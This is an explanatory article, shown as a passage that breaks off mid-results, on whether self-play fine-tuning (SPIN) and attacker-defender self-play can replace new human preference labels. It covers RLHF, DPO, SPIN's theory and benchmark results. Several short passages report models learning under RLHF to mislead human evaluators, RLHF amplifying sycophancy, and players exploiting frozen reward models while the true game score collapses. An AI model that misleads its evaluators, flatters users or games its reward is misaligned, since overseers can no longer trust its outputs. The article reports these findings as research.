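# Self-play fine-tuning and adversarial self-play as substitutes for new human preference labels

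## What are preference labels for, and what would it mean to do without new ones?

A preference label is a judgement, by a person or a model, that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers of language models use large collections of these labels to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Labels take time and money to collect, so researchers have looked for training methods that need no new ones. Two families of methods are based on an idea from game-playing programs, which improve by playing against copies of themselves. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a model learns to tell its own answers from a fixed set of reference answers. In attacker-defender self-play, one model writes prompts meant to cause a failure, another learns to respond well to them, and an automatic judge scores the exchange. Researchers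 have not settled whether either method improves a model beyond the material it starts from.

### From imitating answers to comparing them

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. It builds up that probability one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens already written. The model draws each token from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Training shifts probability from some answers to others, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get the information about which answers to make more likely.

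The simplest source is a set of reference answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers gather prompts with an answer to each and train the model to make those answers more probable, by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SPIN, points out that this loss is lowest when the model's distribution exactly matches that of the reference answers. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate, and a model that imitates perfectly writes only as well as its sources. The loss also has no term for bad answers, so SFT makes a rude or false reply less likely only indirectly, by moving probability towards the reference answers.

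Preference labels record which of two outputs a person prefers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of video clips a second or two long. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to define in a formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

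Nobody can label every attempt that a learning program makes, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to predict the labels. Such a network is a reward model. It gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

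This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same logic to turn the difference between two players' points into the odds of a game. Two answers with equal reward scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 higher than the other has about an 88% chance. To train the reward model, developers minimise $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))]$, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

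Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote reference answers for SFT and then ranked four to nine model answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. They trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the SFT model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

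The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective has two parts:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first part rewards high-scoring answers. The second penalizes the model for drifting from $p_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model called the reference model (unrelated to reference answers). KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\,(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the model favours answers that the frozen copy would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

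Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rearranged, this means that any model implies a reward, namely $\beta\log\,(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What is left is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

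$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured relative to the frozen copy, and gives the most weight to pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, but it needs labels just as much, because a person or some other judge still has to decide which answer is $y_w$. SPIN uses a very similar loss but differs from DPO in how it chooses $y_w$.

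### Why developers want fewer labels

Cost is the obvious reason to do without new human labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that commissioning a human-labelled pair today would cost about $1.30. A pair that open-weight models write and judge costs one or two cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower cost for human labels, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but the labelling took a team of fewer than 20 people roughly nine months, and that delay may matter more to a developer than the expense.

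Banerjee and colleagues also spent equal sums on both kinds of data, and the synthetic pairs did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000. Human labels for general helpfulness overtook them only at $13,000, and only for two of three base models. Human labels for summarisation never overtook them. A language model judged the outputs, and it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, though this check covered only 50 comparisons per task. Cost alone is a reason to replace human labellers with a model, but the resulting method still depends on preference labels.

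Labels also go stale, and this is harder to fix with money. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their labels at the start of training. On the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and so played endless rallies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a related failure in Atari games: a new player trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher marks from it while the real game score plummeted. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to the origin of the labels. People labelled answers from the SFT model. As training proceeds, the model writes answers that resemble those less and less, and even an unlimited supply of labels on the old answers need not make the reward model accurate on the new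 ones. (They propose reweighting the old labels to fit the new answers, which helps and needs no new labelling.)

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the preferences in its own latest batch, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would get 50%. On labels from live conversations, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%. Some of this drop presumably reflects changes in the product and its users as well as in the model. Whatever the cause, the old labels were no longer much use for new conversations, and Meta kept buying fresh ones.

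The labellers Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the label on roughly one comparison in four depended on who gave it. Random disagreement mostly averages out over many labels, but biases that labellers share do not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some familiar ones: longer answers look more helpful, and labellers can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

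The bias people worry about most in preference labels is a preference for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models agree with users more after RLHF, possibly because labellers favour answers that agree with them. Newer evidence suggests the problem is less general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares preferred and rejected answers in three datasets of human labels. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for the Community Alignment dataset leaned slightly against it. Training on some sets of labels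 therefore does seem to encourage flattery, and the effect depends a good deal on who does the labelling and what they think they have been asked to do.

The last reason is that people can't judge everything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points on question answering and programming, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers, because the model had become better at convincing them. One remedy is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that for some research tasks, experts will still disagree on a few of the pieces.

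### Self-play in games, and what replaces the rules

Programs that play board games avoided all of these problems long ago. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved by playing a copy of itself. One copy adjusted how it evaluated positions as it played, while the other stayed fixed. When the learning copy won, the fixed copy adopted its settings. Chen and colleagues trace the history of self-play from Samuel's program through TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero of 2017. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, studied no human games of Go, and surpassed the earlier DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best players.

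Self-play works in games for two reasons. First, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the games stay instructive as the learner improves. Second, the rules determine who won. Applying them takes no human labor, and the result is never wrong, even when no human understands the moves. It is also always up to date, because each game tests the program as it plays now. Winning by the rules is also exactly what the developers want, so a program can't do well in training by scoring well on a flawed proxy for the goal.

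Language has no such rules. If two copies of a model each write a letter of condolence, the rules of English don't determine which one won. Any self-play method for language therefore needs another source of verdicts. SPIN always counts the reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. Nobody has to compare the two, but the verdicts are only as good as the reference answers, and they are wrong whenever the model writes the better one. In attacker-defender self-play, the verdict comes from a judge, which may be a classifier, a language model or an ordinary program. The judge can score situations that nobody foresaw, but it can also make mistakes.

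Two neighbouring approaches use similar terms but still rely on preference judgements. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO), a model competes against itself to produce answers that score well under a preference model, a network that estimates which of two answers people would choose. Other methods have the model grade its own answers and then train on the grades, so the model is the labeller. The word "self" doesn't rule out outside judgement, since the survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, counts a method as self-improvement even if it uses an outside reward model or judge, provided the loop runs without continuing human annotation.

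### Three senses of "beyond the seed data"

Both families start from seed data, which is everything developers fix before self-play begins. In SPIN this is the reference answers, and in attacker-defender training it is the starting prompts. Claims that self-play takes a model "beyond" this data can mean very different things. Suppose a shop hires a trainee to answer customers' letters and gives her a folder of 200 replies by a senior colleague.

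**Better than SFT on the same data.** A second trainee spends the same number of weeks copying out the replies in the same folder. The first trainee drafts her own reply to each letter, compares it with the one in the folder, and works on the differences. If she ends up writing better letters than the copyist, her method made better use of the folder. Both may still write worse than the senior colleague. To show this for a model, researchers need to compare it with one trained by SFT on the same reference answers for as long as SFT keeps helping.

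A much stronger claim is that the trainee's replies are **better than the reference answers**, meaning that customers who see the trainee's reply next to the colleague's, unsigned, choose the trainee's more often. A method that aims at imitation gives no obvious reason to expect this. Beating the copyist is no evidence for it, since the copyist's replies may have been poor.

**Reliability includes handling situations the seed data do not cover.** The trainee's folder covers late parcels and refunds, but nothing like a man who writes in, says he is a customer's husband, and asks for her new address. A reliable trainee refuses him, and the next trickster with a different story, without treating every question about an address as fraud. A colleague who invents such letters for the trainee to practise on plays the attacker's role in attacker-defender self-play.

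The third sense matters most for safety, and success in the other two is little evidence of it. The trainee could write more gracious letters than her senior colleague and still give the man the address. Average scores on ordinary letters would not reveal the problem, because it shows up only when she receives the kind of letter that the folder left out.

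## How does a model learn by telling its own answers from reference answers?

A model's answers can still look quite different from the reference answers after further SFT on those references has stopped helping. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The reference answer says that it has no current data and that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The SFT model replied that 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. SPIN, unlike SFT, uses this reply in training, as an example of what to move away from. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer began by saying it had no up-to-date statistics, and it gave no percentages.

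### Two players, one model

SPIN runs in rounds. The model after $t$ rounds is $p_t$, so $p_0$ is the SFT model, and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the reference answers. Each round is a game between two versions of the same model. The opponent, $p_t$, writes an answer to every prompt in the dataset. The main player is the version in training, which is trained to distinguish those answers from the references.

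Suppose for now that the main player is just a test function $f(x,y)$, which gives each answer a number that should be high for reference answers and low for the opponent's. A good test function makes the average gap between the two as large as possible:

$$\max_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big],\qquad y\sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x),\quad y'\sim p_t(\cdot\mid x)$$

Statisticians call the largest gap that a given class of functions can achieve an integral probability metric, and use it to measure how far apart two distributions are. As it stands, though, the objective has no upper limit, since multiplying $f$ by ten makes the gap ten times as large. Chen and colleagues therefore put the gap through the logistic loss, $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, and minimise that:

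$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

This is the $-\log\sigma$ loss that developers use to train reward models. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.13 when the gap is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4, so widening an already large gap lowers it very little.

Now the opponent needs an update. The next opponent should write answers that $f$ scores highly, which are the ones the main player would mistake for references. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps it close to its starting point, here its previous version:

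$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_t(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The test function $f$ takes the place of the reward, and the exact solution has the same form:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(f(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, rewrite the objective as $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)+\lambda\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $p=\hat p$.

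### How the two steps become one loss

So far each round needs two trainings, one for the test function and one for the opponent. There is also no guarantee that any setting of the model's parameters produces exactly $\hat p$. Chen and colleagues remove both problems by restricting the test function. Solving the formula above for $f$ gives

$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\hat p(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

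The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, as it does in DPO. This suggests letting the main player choose only among functions of the form

$$f_\theta(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}$$

Each of these functions comes from a language model $p_\theta$, and measures how much more probable an answer is under $p_\theta$ than it was under the previous version. Put $f_\theta$ back into the formula for the best opponent, and $p_t$ cancels, leaving $\hat p=p_\theta$. In other words, the best opponent for the next round is the model that the main player has just become. Nobody has to train it, because copying the parameters is enough. Putting $f_\theta$ into the main player's objective gives the SPIN loss:

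$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of a round, $p_\theta$ equals $p_t$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the reference answer relative to that of the model's own answer. Only the change in this relative probability since the last round affects the loss. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss on a pair can therefore fall below $\log 2$ while the reference answer is still the less probable of the two.

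The whole algorithm is short:

1. The current model $p_t$ writes one answer $y'$ to each prompt in the dataset.
2. A program pairs each of these with the reference answer $y$ to the same prompt.
3. Developers train a copy of $p_t$ to minimise $L_{\text{SPIN}}$, keeping $p_t$ itself fixed in the denominators.
4. The trained copy becomes $p_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, using only the first exchange of each dialogue. OpenAI's models wrote these dialogues, although the paper describes the reference answers as human. On eight A100 GPUs, generating the answers took about an hour and a half per round. Training took 4.3 hours in the first round and 8.6 in each later one because the later training sets also included the answers from the previous round, according to the notes to the released code. The algorithm above leaves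 out this reuse.

### The loss next to DPO's

With the logistic loss, SPIN's formula has exactly the shape of DPO's. What differs is the origin of each part.

| Part of the loss | DPO | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to make more likely | The one a judge preferred | The reference answer |
| Answer to make less likely | The one a judge rejected | The answer that $p_t$ wrote |
| Model in the denominators | Usually the SFT model, throughout | The previous round's model, new each round |
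| Constant in front of the logarithms | $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the SFT model | $\lambda$, the penalty for drifting from the previous round's model |
| Function applied to the gap | $-\log\sigma$, which follows from the Bradley-Terry model | Any function that meets a few mild conditions; in practice also $-\log\sigma$ |

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) accordingly treats each round of SPIN as a run of DPO with the previous model as the reference model. The moving reference matters, though. SPIN's penalty limits only how far the model moves within a round, so after several rounds the model can be a long way from where it began. (The same paper tries a version that also ties the model to the original one.)

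DPO's implicit reward estimates what a judge prefers, so if judges are split evenly between two answers, the answers should end up with equal rewards. SPIN has no judge, and its test function estimates whether an answer came from the references or the model. Suppose the reference answers tend to end with an offer of further help and the model's answers don't. The offer is then strong evidence that an answer is a reference, and training will reinforce it as readily as accuracy. Whether SPIN improves a model or only makes it more like the references therefore depends on how the references differ from the model's own answers.

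### Adversarial networks and imitation learning

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, used this kind of game long before SPIN. In a GAN, a generator network produces samples such as images, while a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator then learns to fool the discriminator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SPIN draws on this work. With a linear loss, SPIN's main player has the same objective as the Wasserstein GAN, a well-known variant. With the logistic loss, its objective is close to that of the relativistic GAN, which also scores real and generated samples relative to each other.

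SPIN uses two versions of one network and keeps the opponent fixed for a whole round. In a GAN, the generator and discriminator are separate networks, and the discriminator can become so good that the generator has nothing useful to learn from.

SPIN is also related to imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains the learner to repeat what the expert did in each situation, as SFT does for text. A known weakness of behavioural cloning is that the demonstrations don't show what to do in situations the expert never encountered, including those that result from the learner's own mistakes. Adversarial imitation learning instead lets the learner act, trains a discriminator to tell its behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

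Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN is an adversarial imitation learning method. In their scheme, these methods differ in which distance between expert and learner they minimise. Generative adversarial imitation learning, the best-known older method, minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. SPIN minimises the total variation distance with a linear loss and $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ with the logistic loss.

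SFT minimises that last distance, so in theory SPIN and SFT have the same target, and a model that reached it by either method would write the same answers. If SPIN does better than SFT on the same data, the reason must be how the two methods behave when limited data and training keep both from reaching the target. The shared target also limits how good the model can become.

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) derived an algorithm very close to SPIN from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that an expert's behaviour seems to maximise and then trains the learner on it. They show that this is equivalent to a game that contrasts the reward of the reference answer with that of the model's own answer, even though the data contain no preference pairs.

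Their toy example has three possible answers, which the starting model finds equally likely, and a dataset containing only the third. SFT run to convergence gives the third answer a probability of 1. Their method, with a reward between 0 and $R$, gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 0.79 if $R/\beta=2$. The other two answers keep some probability, which seems sensible because one demonstration is weak evidence that they are always wrong. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly reports that such methods preserve more variety in a model's answers than SFT does. It is less clear how far this carries over to SPIN, because the penalty in the toy example ties the model permanently to its starting point, while SPIN moves that point every round.

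### Where the rounds lead

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about SPIN. The first says when training should stop. It assumes that the loss $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, which holds for the logistic loss and several other common ones. It also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. Then:

- If $p_t=p_{\text{data}}$, the current model already minimises the loss, for any $\lambda$.
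- If $p_t\neq p_{\text{data}}$, there is some $\lambda$ for which the current model does not minimise the loss.

The proof of the first part uses symmetry. When $p_t=p_{\text{data}}$, both answers in a pair come from the same distribution, so they are equally likely to appear in either order. Any test function that produces a gap of $z$ for one order produces $-z$ for the other. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, which the current model achieves without changing.

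For the second part, take a model that imitates the references perfectly and write its loss as a function $g(\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0$ this is $\ell(0)$, the same as for the unchanged model. The slope there is

$$g'(0)=\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_t)+\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})\big]$$

Both divergences are positive when the distributions differ, and $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so the slope is negative. For small enough $\lambda$, the perfect imitator therefore has a lower loss than the unchanged model.

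This result shows only that a model that had reached $p_{\text{data}}$ would stay there, not that the rounds ever get there. The $\lambda$ in the second part may also have to change as the model changes.

The second theorem says where each round ends up. It assumes the logistic loss, a training run that finds the lowest possible loss, and a model flexible enough to represent the result. Under those conditions

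$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

To prove the theorem, take two answers to the same prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The probability that $y_1$ is the reference and $y_2$ is the model's answer is $a=p_{\text{data}}(y_1)\,p_t(y_2)$, and the probability of the reverse is $b=p_{\text{data}}(y_2)\,p_t(y_1)$. If the test function scores $y_1$ higher by $z$, these cases contribute $a\,\ell(z)+b\,\ell(-z)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is lowest at $z=\log(a/b)$, the log of the true odds that $y_1$ is the reference. The test function that gives this gap for every pair is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$, plus any term that depends only on the prompt. Setting $\lambda\log(p_{t+1}/p_t)$ equal to it and taking exponentials gives the theorem.

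So answers that appear more often in the references than in the model's output gain probability, and answers that the model writes too often lose it. The exponent $1/\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. With the logistic loss, this also means that progress is possible without picking a particular $\lambda$. The update leaves the model unchanged only if $p_{\text{data}}/p_t$ is the same for every answer, which makes the two distributions equal. Until then the model keeps changing, but it doesn't necessarily get closer to the reference distribution.

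### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The first is the reference answer 80% of the time, so $p_{\text{data}}=(0.8,\,0.2)$, and the model starts at $p_0=(0.5,\,0.5)$.

With $\lambda=1$, the exponent is 1 and $p_t$ cancels, so the model reaches the target in one round: $p_1=p_{\text{data}}$. With $\lambda=2$, the new probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{p_t\,p_{\text{data}}}$. The first round gives $\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}=0.632$ and $\sqrt{0.5\times0.2}=0.316$, which rescale to 0.667 and 0.333. The first answer's probability then rises to 0.739 in the second round and 0.771 in the third, and it approaches 0.8 with further rounds.

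For other values of $\lambda$ it is easier to work with log-odds. Let $u_t$ be the logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's, and let $u^*$ be the same quantity for the references, here $\log 4$. Taking the ratio of the two answers' updates removes the normalising constant, and taking logarithms leaves

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,(u^*-u_t)$$

Subtracting $u^*$ from both sides gives

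$$u_{t+1}-u^*=\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)(u_t-u^*)$$

Each round therefore multiplies the error in log-odds by $1-1/\lambda$. The error shrinks to zero only if this factor lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, which means $\lambda>\tfrac12$. The table shows the first answer's probability after each of three ideal rounds.

| $\lambda$ | Error multiplied by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
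| 5 | 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.864 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.999999 | below $10^{-48}$ | almost exactly 1 |

Above 1 the model approaches the target steadily. Between ½ and 1 it overshoots, but by less each time. At ½ it jumps back and forth forever, and below ½ the jumps grow. The same is true with more than two answers, because the same equation holds for the log-odds between any two of them, as long as both answers have some probability under both distributions.

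Chen and colleagues note that a smaller $\lambda$ means a larger change per round, but they give no lower limit for $\lambda$. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for $\lambda\ge1$, each ideal round cuts $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_t)$ to at most $1-1/\lambda$ times its previous value. They also prove that, in a bounded version of the game with a linear loss, the average of the models from all the rounds approaches equilibrium. In practice, developers use the last model, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

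The experiments used values well outside the safe range. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$, which their code and experimental details call $\beta$, to 0.1 in the first three rounds and raised it to 5.0 in the last. If training had followed the ideal update at 0.1, the model's errors would have grown ninefold and changed sign each round. Instead, its average benchmark score rose in all four rounds, so the ideal update can't be a good description of the training.

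### Why real training need not follow the ideal update

The theorem describes the bottom of the loss, and training starts at the top of the slope. SPIN's gradient has the same form as the one Rafailov and colleagues derive for DPO. Writing $z$ for the gap between the two scores in a pair, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPIN}}=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

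At the start of a round, $z=0$ for every pair, so $\sigma(-z)$ is ½. The first step therefore has the same direction for every $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ affects only its length.

In the two-answer example, if the log-odds is the model's only parameter and training uses plain gradient descent with $\lambda=0.1$ and a step size of 1, the first step raises the log-odds by 0.015. After 48 steps the first answer's probability is about 0.667, the value the ideal update with $\lambda=2$ would give. After about 98 steps it passes 0.8. Getting close to the absurd 0.999999 that minimizes the loss takes thousands of steps. A developer who stops early enough avoids the overshoot, and the next round starts from a model that has moved a reasonable amount in the right direction.

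Chen and colleagues kept training short. They went through the data twice per round in batches of 64, or roughly 1,600 updates in the first round and 3,100 in each later one. The learning rate, which scales every update, peaked at $5\times10^{-7}$ in the first two rounds and $10^{-7}$ in the last two. Their optimiser, RMSProp, also divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying all the gradients by ten would therefore leave the steps nearly unchanged, so the factor $\lambda$ at the front of the gradient mostly cancels out and the learning rate determines the step size.

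$\lambda$ still controls when a pair stops having an effect. The weight $\sigma(-z)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once $z$ reaches about 2.2. With $\lambda=0.1$, that happens when the two log-ratios differ by 22. If the whole difference came from a reference answer of 200 tokens, each token would have become about 12% more probable. With $\lambda=5$, the weight falls to 0.1 at a difference of just 0.44, so raising $\lambda$ in the last round limits how far training moves the model.

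Limited data also keeps the model from reaching the ideal update. In the proof, the loss has a minimum because the same answer sometimes appears as the reference and sometimes as the model's own. With long answers and one reference per prompt, that almost never happens. For a single pair of different answers, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum. (If the two answers are identical, the loss is constant, a case Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to address in *SPACE*.) A sufficiently flexible model that minimised the loss on such a dataset would widen the gaps without limit, so the method depends on stopping early.

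However, short training doesn't guarantee a small step. Li, Zhang and colleagues recorded the size of the gradient while running SPIN with the settings that Chen and colleagues recommend. It quickly fell from near $10^4$ to around $10^{-4}$, most likely because the model had already separated nearly all its training pairs by a wide margin, so that $\sigma(-z)$ was close to zero almost everywhere. Those runs probably took much more than a small step, even if they didn't follow the theorem's formula either.

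The reuse of old answers shifts the target as well. From the second round on, half of the answers to move away from came from the model before $p_t$. The best test function then compares $p_{\text{data}}$ with the average of the two older models, $m=\tfrac12(p_t+p_{t-1})$, and the ideal update becomes

$$p_{t+1}\;\propto\;p_t\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{m}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

$p_{\text{data}}$ is then no longer an exact stopping point. If the model in the example has just reached 0.8 and its predecessor was at 0.739, a further round with $\lambda=2$ moves it to 0.814. The effect is small here, but it means the stopping theorem, which holds exactly for the algorithm as published, holds only approximately for the version used in the experiments.

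## Do SPIN's results show that it can replace preference labels?

The main evidence for SPIN is a 2024 experiment in which Chen and colleagues ran it for four rounds on 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k. They started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a small open model that Hugging Face had made by training Mistral-7B with SFT on all 200,000 dialogues in that dataset. They compared SPIN with SFT for one more pass through the data, and with a model trained by DPO on about 62,000 pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had labeled the better one.

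SPIN outperformed both, which is good evidence that it gets more out of a set of reference answers than further SFT does. The result is much weaker evidence that developers can do without preference labels, because the reference answers came from a stronger model and most of the tests didn't measure what people prefer.

### The scores

Chen and colleagues evaluated SPIN on the six tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. All scores are out of 100.

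| Training | ARC | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
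| SPIN, round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| DPO after SPIN | 66.47 | 60.07 | 78.06 | 37.98 | 86.17 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

Over four rounds, SPIN raised the average test score by 5.0 points. More than three quarters of that gain came from GSM8K (up 12.2 points) and TruthfulQA (up 11.2). WinoGrande fell by 0.5 and MMLU by 0.9, though MMLU fell more with further SFT (3.0) and with DPO (2.4).

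Chen and colleagues also checked whether simpler training would work as well as SPIN. The extra epoch of SFT lowered the average score. In a separate run that started from Mistral-7B, the second and third epochs of SFT added no more than one point. With longer training in SPIN's first round, the score levelled off after about two epochs, below what the second round reached with fresh answers from the updated model.

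So SPIN did go beyond the seed data in the first of the three senses: it beat SFT on the same reference answers. (A later variant by Wang and colleagues even scored slightly higher with 50,000 reference answers than SFT did with 200,000.)

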